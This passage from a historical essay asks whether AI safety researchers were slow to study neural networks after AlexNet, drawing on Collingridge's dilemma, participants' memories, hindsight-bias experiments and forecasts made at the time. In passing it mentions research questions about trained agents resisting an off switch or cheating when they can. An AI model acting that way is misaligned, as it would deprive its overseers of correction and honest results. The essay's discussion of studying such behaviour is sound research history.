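Inherited questions can have the same effect as inherited subjects. Shapira, Youtie and Li (2015) found that social scientists had made a solid start on synthetic biology by using an existing framework for the ethical, legal and social implications of research. But they had paid less attention to anticipating what might come next than those who studied nanotechnology. MIRI's 2014 agenda was somewhat similar, in that it applied an established theory of agents to new problems and left the study of computer vision to others.

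### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the best-known account of why it is hard to respond early to a new technology. When a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, society depends on it and it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and that its effects appear only as people build it into products and use it on a large scale.

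AI safety researchers faced both halves of this dilemma. In 2005 nobody had invested much in any particular route to advanced AI, but researchers didn't know which route they would need to make safe. By 2020 the likely route was much clearer, and large companies were committed to it. On this view, starting on neural networks around 2015 was a compromise between acting before the likely route was clear and waiting until companies were hard to redirect. Defenders of that timing can argue that an earlier start would have been a guess.

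The argument for waiting is stronger for regulation than for research. A government that restricted image classifiers in 2013 would have imposed real burdens while knowing very little. Two researchers who spent six months training small networks to leave an off switch alone would have risked only that time, since they could have gone back to other work if deep learning had faded. Experiments also reduce the ignorance that makes early control difficult, so Collingridge's dilemma is as much a reason to start research early as to delay regulation.

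Scholars have questioned the dilemma. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) identifies assumptions it makes about timing, knowledge and power, and points out that Collingridge also criticised the dilemma and proposed ways to keep a technology controllable. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling observe that writers on responsible innovation cite him far more than they engage with his ideas.

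In a 1974 letter, Berg and his colleagues asked for a temporary halt to two kinds of recombinant DNA experiment. Scientists refined the restrictions and partly lifted them at Asilomar the next year. This shows that early control can work even when scientists know little about the risks, in this case because they could correct mistakes within months.

AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 possible cases of people trying to prevent a problem a decade or more ahead. Almost all of them had useful feedback, meaning they could find out whether their efforts were working and adjust, even where the researcher had expected little. Swiss military planners preparing mountain defences, for example, could watch other countries' wars to learn which equipment and tactics worked.

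AI Impacts offered two explanations. Feedback may be common, and AI safety researchers should expect some too, or AI risk may be a rare exception because people have to control the first superintelligent system correctly at the first attempt. Writers at MIRI leaned towards the second view, which made mathematical proof attractive to them. Even if that view is right about superintelligence, researchers could have used DQN from 2013 to get feedback on smaller questions, such as whether a trained agent would cheat when it could. The AI risk community hardly used this source of evidence until 2016 or 2017. The delay was a larger loss than it would have been in toxicology, because AI safety researchers had so little else to test their ideas on.

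### Whether the lag was unusual

Six cases are too few to show much about how fast risk fields normally respond. If AI safety were an ordinary risk field and the other five were a fair sample, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth, so it would come last one time in six by chance. Its third place is therefore no evidence that it responded promptly, and even last place would have been only weak evidence of negligence.

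The five cases are also not a fair sample. People remember Asilomar because scientists acted early, and the Morris worm because it did so much damage. A technology whose risks nobody studied for forty years, and which caused no disaster in that time, would be unlikely to appear in a table like this, so the known cases probably make risk fields look faster than they are. Writers also choose cases to suit an argument. RAND published a study of four historical examples of technology governance, including nuclear technology, because people were already using such analogies to justify proposals for governing AI.

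The AI Impacts survey covered a wider range of cases, but it gathered them from internet searches, friends and a bounty for good leads. One researcher spent about half an hour on each case and scored it from 0 to 10 for how closely it resembled early action on a novel threat with little feedback. Szilárd's efforts scored 7.24 and the Asilomar conference 5.70. No new case scored higher than Szilárd's efforts, although more than half would have at the top of their uncertainty range. The survey was about how far ahead people acted, so it has no figures for how long an existing field took to respond to a new result.

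The nearest thing to a systematic measurement comes from chemistry. Halden (2014), in *Epistemology of Contaminants of Emerging Concern and Literature Meta-analysis*, counted yearly publications on 12 contaminants. He dated the start of concern by a rule that required, among other things, at least four yearly increases within five years. For the ten substances that had already peaked, research took an average of 14.1 years to climb from obscurity to its highest level, with a standard deviation of 3.6 years. If they were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true average would be

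$$14.1 \pm 2.26 \times \frac{3.6}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 11.5 \text{ to } 16.7 \text{ years}$$

Halden calls his substances a convenience sample, however, and he chose ones that had already attracted a lot of attention. His average may also be too short, because he had to leave out nanomaterials and microplastics, on which research was still growing.

Halden's figure of 14.1 years doesn't include the time before concern begins. Microplastics first appear in his database in 1976, according to *Characteristics and Meta Data of Specific Contaminants of Emerging Concern* (2014), but concern about them took off only in 2008, 32 years later. AI safety's 33 months belong to this earlier stage, so they aren't comparable to the 14.1 years. A comparison would need the year when safety research on neural networks peaks, but that research's share of machine learning papers was still rising in 2026.

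There is more research on delays in government. *Time lags in environmental governance*, a review of publications from 1992 to 2024, found 76 on delays in responding to a problem and 86 on delays in carrying out a policy. More than 40% concerned climate change. Neither this work nor the medical research that Morris and colleagues reviewed measures how long researchers in an existing risk field take to turn to a new technology, and there seems to be no systematic study of that question.

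People who study hazards generally see slow responses as normal. *Adequate and anticipatory research on the potential hazards of emerging technologies* (2014) describes past research on environmental and health risks as "too little and too late", and suggests spending 5% to 15% of a new technology's research budget on its hazards. Safety made up about 2% of AI research articles between 2017 and 2022, even on a broad definition. That figure counts articles rather than spending, but the gap suggests that the amount of AI safety research may have been a bigger problem than when it started.

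A wait of about three years before the first funded work on neural networks was, then, probably not unusual for a young field, and the two best-dated changes of direction in older fields took four times as long. But the AI risk community had the advantage of being much smaller than toxicology or cryptography. If a handful of people had changed their minds, much of the community could have changed direction within a year, without retraining a profession or replacing its laboratories. A stricter test would therefore compare it with other small groups that formed around a predicted danger, and would choose those groups before checking how quickly they responded.

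## What participants remember, and how hindsight affects the verdict

Several people who worked on AI or AI risk between 2012 and 2021 have since described what they thought then. Their accounts can explain choices that grants and papers don't, such as ignoring a result. But nearly all of them spoke after deep learning had succeeded, and people remember their old opinions differently once they know how things turned out.

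### A student who changed course in 2012

David Krueger, who later worked with the safety teams at FHI and DeepMind, gave an account of these years in 2026. As an undergraduate in 2009, he heard a neuroscience professor in Houston give a five-minute talk on deep learning, which ended with the conventional wisdom that such networks didn't work. In late 2012, while deciding between seven subjects for graduate school, he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online course on neural networks. AlexNet impressed him, and so did a network that wrote rambling text one letter at a time and made up plausible new words. He had thought that AI like that in science fiction was at least a century away. He says that in one afternoon he changed his estimate to a couple of decades.

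Krueger began a master's degree at the University of Montreal in 2013, when deep learning was still a fringe subject with only a handful of research groups. He wondered whether his new colleagues had good reasons not to worry about human extinction, were looking forward to it, or had never thought about it. Most had never thought about it. When he told them over drinks that a superhuman AI would probably "eat the earth", they looked at him as if he were crazy. One of his supervisors, Yoshua Bengio, blamed such fears on too much science fiction. Bengio later accepted that a few people should study the problem, and he now campaigns on it.

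This account suggests that the delay came partly from the little respect that people who understood neural networks had for those who worried about AI, a cause that barely appears in the written records. According to Krueger, even Stuart Russell had little standing in Montreal, because deep learning researchers associated him with an older kind of AI. A student there who wanted to study the safety of neural networks in 2013 would have had trouble finding a supervisor who took the idea seriously.

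Krueger's decision to study in Montreal supports his story, since few people would have chosen the laboratory there in 2013 without high hopes for deep learning. He also reproduces an email that he sent to his research group after the Future of Life Institute's open letter of 2015. In it he called for a "radical refocusing of research" on AI risk, and it drew 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. An email from the time is better evidence than a memory, but he didn't mention neural networks in it, so it confirms only that he was worried about AI by 2015. His choice of degree and his own account are the only evidence that AlexNet changed his forecast in 2012.

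He also corrected a mistake about dates. He had implied that Russell began speaking publicly about AI risk after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, then found that Russell had raised the subject at a conference in 2013. An error of one year is easy to make, but it would matter in measuring a delay of three years.

Krueger remembers 2016 as the year machine learning researchers started to treat AI safety with polite respect. The *Timeline of AI safety* describes growing mainstream attention from 2014. These accounts are compatible, because the timeline mostly covers public figures and the press, while Krueger was talking to researchers at conferences.

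His career also shows how long it could take to act on the right conclusion. He spent the start of his degree learning basic programming, and his account of the next two years describes arguments with colleagues but no safety experiments. If someone who was convinced within weeks of AlexNet needed years to begin such research, the field's delay can't have been due only to people failing to see what was coming.

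### What MIRI's side concedes

In a forum discussion in about 2021, a critic claimed that MIRI had bet heavily against deep learning and lost. A commenter who referred to MIRI as "we" agreed that this was true in two ways. Before deep learning took off, Yudkowsky had not expected neural networks to be important. He thought some other approach, neither neural networks nor hand-written rules, would reach milestones such as winning at Go. MIRI also believed that nobody could make deep learning systems safe, so it tried to find a kind of AI that would be easier to align. It expected to fail but thought the attempt worthwhile.

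Yudkowsky's forecast was wrong, but even someone who had predicted the rise of deep learning perfectly could have decided to search for safer kinds of AI. Either the mistaken forecast or that decision would have led MIRI to publish papers that ignored neural networks, so we can't tell from the papers alone which mattered more.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Yudkowsky agreed that his intuition about neural networks had been wrong, although people who have discussed the interview disagree about which kinds of network he meant.

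Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, thinks the mistake was unimportant. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, he wrote that symbolic (rule-based) AI versus deep learning was "never a crux" for Yudkowsky. Sabien compared the future of AI to a game against a strong chess program, where everyone can predict that the program will win even though nobody can predict its moves in the middle of the game. He argued that Yudkowsky could similarly be wrong about methods and still be right that a sufficiently capable AI would be very hard to make safe. Sabien added that he could not speak for Yudkowsky with authority.

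This works better as a defence of MIRI's warnings than of its research. A player who can't predict the middle of the game should prepare for several possibilities, and by 2014 neural networks were an obvious one. Sabien was also writing a decade later, when his employer had a reason to play down a bad forecast. But the early texts partly support him, because they defined advanced AI without reference to method before anyone criticised them for choosing the wrong method.

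### A vivid memory that was wrong

In the same comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a critic of MIRI who posts as Yarrow wrote that Yudkowsky had claimed in about 2015 or 2016 that symbolic AI was more likely than deep learning to lead to human-level AI. Another commenter called this "made up" and quoted a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky said that old-fashioned symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence "even if you run them on a computer the size of the moon." Yarrow replied that Yudkowsky had said it in a Facebook group, but Yarrow later withdrew the recollection.

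Yarrow told the story in other discussions too, once dating the exchange to around 2017. In another discussion, Yarrow claimed to remember it vividly because of having talked to Yudkowsky directly. Yarrow then searched for the old Facebook comments and found them. On 18 January 2026, Yarrow added a note to each post, saying that the recollections were wrong in important details and that readers should treat them as unreliable. According to the note, the exchanges took place from about 2016 to 2018, and another MIRI employee, Rob Bensinger, also took part.

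An earlier version of the story, probably by the same author, appeared as a forum question in 2023. The poster remembered reading a discussion, not taking part in one, and was more sure that Yudkowsky had doubted neural networks than that he had preferred symbolic AI. By 2025, the claim that he had preferred symbolic AI had become the main accusation.

The correction removes a piece of evidence that Yudkowsky still favoured symbolic AI in 2017, which a historian might have used to date his change of mind. It does not show that he had confidence in deep learning by then. Yarrow was there, remembered the event clearly and was honest enough to publish the correction, yet the memory was wrong after less than ten years. Other people's memories of the period are probably no better, and most have never been checked against a document.

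Some witnesses state the limits of what they know. In late 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo recalled that Paul Christiano had been optimistic about language models when Ngo visited OpenAI in the summer of 2018, months before GPT-2 came out. Ngo said he didn't know how far OpenAI had got with GPT-2 by then. A historian can use his recollection as a lead in deciding which emails and drafts to look for.

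### The experiments on hindsight

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the first well-known experiments on hindsight in the 1970s. In a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, he asked people to read a short passage about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew anything about. One group estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Fischhoff told each of the other groups that a different one of the four had happened, then asked them for the same estimates.

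| Outcome | Average estimate without knowing the result | Average estimate by people told that this was the result |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |

Everyone had read the same passage. People who believed the British had won found a British victory likely, and people who believed the Gurkhas had won raised their estimate for the Gurkhas by a similar proportion. Both groups also changed their minds about which facts in the passage mattered. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the result, or as other people would. They still gave the reported result too high a probability, so they were mostly unaware of how much it had influenced them.

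Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975) also tested people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher estimates than they had for events they believed had happened, and lower ones for events they believed had not. About two-thirds showed this pattern after two weeks, and more than four-fifths after three to six months. People who now recall what they thought of AlexNet are looking back a decade or more.

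Hindsight bias is real but usually moderate. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined more than a hundred studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. The bias was smaller in people who were familiar with the task. Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't.

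Warning people about hindsight bias does little to reduce it. Asking them to explain how things could have gone differently helps more. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) reduced the bias by asking people to explain how an experiment might have had the opposite result. Arkes and colleagues (1988) reduced it among neuropsychologists by asking for a reason in favour of each possible diagnosis. But Sanna and colleagues (2002) found that asking for too many alternatives could backfire. People who tried to list ten found it hard, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome had been inevitable.

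These results allow a rough correction. Suppose someone today thinks that a well-informed person at the end of 2013 should have given neural networks a 50% chance of leading to advanced AI. In the British–Gurkha experiment, learning that the British had won raised readers' estimates of that outcome by 23 points. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average effect across studies would be about 10 points. Subtracting these amounts leaves 27% to 40%. The correction could be larger, because people in 2026 use neural networks every day, while Fischhoff's readers only read one sentence about the outcome.

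### What people expected at the time

Forecasts recorded at the time don't depend on memory. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked several groups of AI researchers and philosophers when machines would match people at most jobs, and 170 of them replied. The median estimate was an even chance by 2040. Müller and Bostrom also asked which kinds of research might contribute most, and allowed more than one answer.

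| Approach | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 48% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures (designs that combine many mental skills) | 42% |
| Methods taken from neuroscience | 42% |
| Artificial neural networks | 40% |
| Methods that nobody knew yet | about a third |
| Logic-based systems | 21% |

Both sides of the dispute can use these answers. Neural networks did not stand out, so someone following expert opinion would not have abandoned every other approach for them. But they were close to the top and had almost twice the support of logic-based systems. FHI, where Bostrom worked, had this result, so the AI risk community must have had expert evidence that neural networks were a serious possibility.

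Forecasts for Go were too cautious, but they were reasonable when people made them. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, author of one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that beating the best players might take ten more years, about the same as Bostrom's estimate. That December, Chris Maddison and colleagues, three of them at DeepMind or Google Brain, described a deep network that chose the same move as an expert 55% of the time. Without looking ahead, it beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 97% of games. Anyone who had accepted Coulom's estimate in the spring had good reason to shorten it by the end of the year.

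The long record of disappointment with neural networks was harder to interpret. In an online discussion in 2023, two people recalled how well networks could read handwritten digits in about 2007 or 2008. One remembered this as a sign of how astonishingly unimpressive neural networks had been, and the other remembered it as the first real leap in decades. Neither has a forecast on record from 2008 that would show what he thought at the time.

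People also forget how promising the alternatives looked. Four of them received a lot of attention between 2011 and 2015 but did not lead to today's AI.

| Alternative | Why it looked promising | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Watson, IBM's question-answering system | It beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. | IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business in 2022. |
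| Simulation of the brain | In January 2013 the European Union chose the Human Brain Project for funding of around €1 billion over ten years. | The project ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain. |
| Vicarious, a company with its own brain-inspired design | In October 2013 it claimed to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep programs out. | Alphabet bought it in 2022 for a robotics business. |
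| Learning by building small programs | In December 2015, Lake and colleagues reported 3.3% errors at recognising a new written character from one example, against 4.5% for people and 13.5% for a deep network. | It remained mainly a research method. |

Histories of AI now begin with AlexNet because they were written after GPT-3. In 2012, AlexNet was one impressive result among several, and it had less to do with general intelligence than Watson, which seemed to answer questions on any subject. A person who changed careers after every spectacular result would have switched to work like Watson 20 months before AlexNet.

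### Whether hindsight excuses the delay

Defenders of the safety researchers have a strong argument from this record. Critics know which method won, so they notice the evidence for it and overlook the evidence for its rivals. They can't correct for this by trying to be fair, since Fischhoff's readers tried and failed. Experts at the time were divided, and other methods also had successes. On this view, critics call the researchers late mostly because of what they themselves learned after 2016.

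The usual reply is that the evidence must have been good enough, because some people drew the right conclusion at the time. Krueger did so in late 2012. Shane Legg had already been predicting human-level AI for the 2020s, and he had co-founded DeepMind to build it.

But people remember Krueger and Legg because they turned out to be right. Those who were equally sure of Watson or brain simulation have no reason to write essays about how early they understood. A made-up example shows how much this can distort the picture. Suppose that 100 people each committed to one of five approaches in 2013. Ten of them had real insight and a 60% chance of picking the winner, while the other 90 guessed and had a 20% chance. On average, 6 of the insightful people and 18 of the guessers would be right. The chance that a person who was right had real insight is then

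$$\frac{6}{6 + 18} = 25\%$$

An interviewer who spoke only to these 24 people would conclude that the future had been fairly easy to predict. The other 76, including four with real insight, would have nothing to report.

A person's reasons for a prediction are better evidence of insight than its success. Krueger gives specific reasons. Hinton and Bengio had persuaded him that a system needs to learn its own internal descriptions of the world, which build on one another in layers and combine many separate features. These reasons apply to today's language models as well as to AlexNet. But he wrote them down in 2026, and Vicarious and the Human Brain Project also had detailed arguments. Legg's reasons have held up only in part. He relied on the growth of computing power, which proved decisive, but also on discoveries in neuroscience that have contributed little to recent systems.

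Records of spending from the time don't depend on anyone's memory. Google bought Hinton's small company in March 2013 and DeepMind ten months later, and Facebook hired the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun in December 2013. These companies clearly thought deep learning was valuable, but they didn't have to believe it would lead to human-level AI. Large investments also went to other AI systems, such as the $1 billion that IBM announced for Watson in January 2014.

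The reply therefore shows that an attentive person could reach the right conclusion in 2012 or 2013, but critics can't use it to prove that everyone who missed it was careless.

The defence has a weakness of its own, because safety researchers did not need to be sure. Suppose a year of early work on neural networks costs $C$, is worth $V$ if they turn out to be the route to advanced AI, and is worth nothing otherwise. With probability $p$ that they are the route, the work is worth doing if

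$$pV > C \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{C}{V}$$

If early work would be worth five times its cost, a 20% chance is enough to justify it. The estimate of 27% to 40% for the end of 2013 is above that threshold even after the correction for hindsight. Someone who thought early work was worth only twice its cost would need a 50% chance, and could reasonably have waited. The disagreement is then about how useful early experiments would have been, which hindsight about AlexNet does little to settle.

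### Three different verdicts

"Safety researchers were late" can mean that they were late judged by what we know now, late judged by the evidence they had then, or late enough to cause harm. People often argue for one of these claims and then conclude another.

Safety researchers were late to turn to deep learning, as things turned out. Neural networks became the main route to advanced AI, and the first known grants for safety work on them came 33 months after AlexNet. This verdict can rely on hindsight because it describes events without blaming anyone, and it would be true even if nobody could have predicted deep learning's success.

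Whether safety researchers were late given the evidence depends on how good their judgement was, which a bad result does not settle. In his comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Sabien calls an ambitious research project that MIRI began in 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it produced essentially nothing. By the same reasoning, researchers who missed an opportunity may still have decided well.

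*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* applies this standard to another old opinion, that AI would improve very quickly from roughly human level to far beyond it. It argues that great confidence in this was unreasonable in the early 2000s because the arguments already had significant gaps. Part of its evidence is that people later published counterarguments that the early writers had not addressed. Later events can be fair evidence if they reveal something that people could have worked out earlier.

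Christiano's 2016 argument for studying existing methods could have been made as early as the end of 2013. It required only a reasonable chance that people would build advanced AI by extending those methods, which DQN had already made plausible, and it didn't depend on AlphaGo. Yet nobody in the AI risk community seems to have set it out so clearly in the intervening three years.

What counts as late also depends on how large a response one expects. The table gives a judgement of what the evidence supported at four dates.

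| Date | Evidence by then | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 | AlexNet, with Watson's win still recent | Learn how the networks work and follow the subject |
| December 2013 | DQN, and an ImageNet contest full of deep networks | Try one or two small experiments |
| December 2014 | A network that chose expert moves in Go, and a year of work on adversarial examples | Discuss neural networks in any technical agenda and fund several projects |
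| March 2016 | AlphaGo's win against Lee Sedol | Put a large part of technical work into neural networks |

By this standard, nobody was late in 2012. The grants of July 2015 came about seven months after several projects had become reasonable, which is hardly slow for a new funder. MIRI's plan to move half its research team to machine learning came two months after AlphaGo's match. The clear failure was the delay in running small experiments. The AI risk community had a good reason to try them from the end of 2013, but the best-known ones appeared in 2017. Someone who thinks only near-certainty justifies new research could defend even that delay, but MIRI could hardly do so, since it was pursuing research it expected to fail.

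The harm done by the delay is the hardest part to establish, because it depends on what an earlier start would have achieved. For one important method, the harm was probably small. Christiano and colleagues had shown how to train agents on human preferences 20 months before GPT-2 came out, so the method was ready before there was a language model to use it on. An early start also doesn't guarantee progress. Researchers began to study adversarial examples in December 2013 and still had no complete solution more than a decade later.

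On MIRI's view, the delay did even less harm. If nobody could have made deep learning safe in the time available, two more years of experiments would not have changed that. But MIRI was predicting what research would find before anyone had done much of it.

The number of trained people is a more likely loss. Kirchner and colleagues found that writing on alignment doubled about every 14 months after 2017. If the same growth had begun a year earlier, the field would have produced

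$$2^{12/14} \approx 1.8$$

times as much in each later year. That is an upper limit, since much of the growth came from new money and from public interest in AI, and an earlier experiment would not have brought forward either. A few more people with two or three years of practice would still have made a difference in 2016, when DeepMind, OpenAI and Berkeley were all looking for safety researchers and very few candidates had ever trained a neural network.
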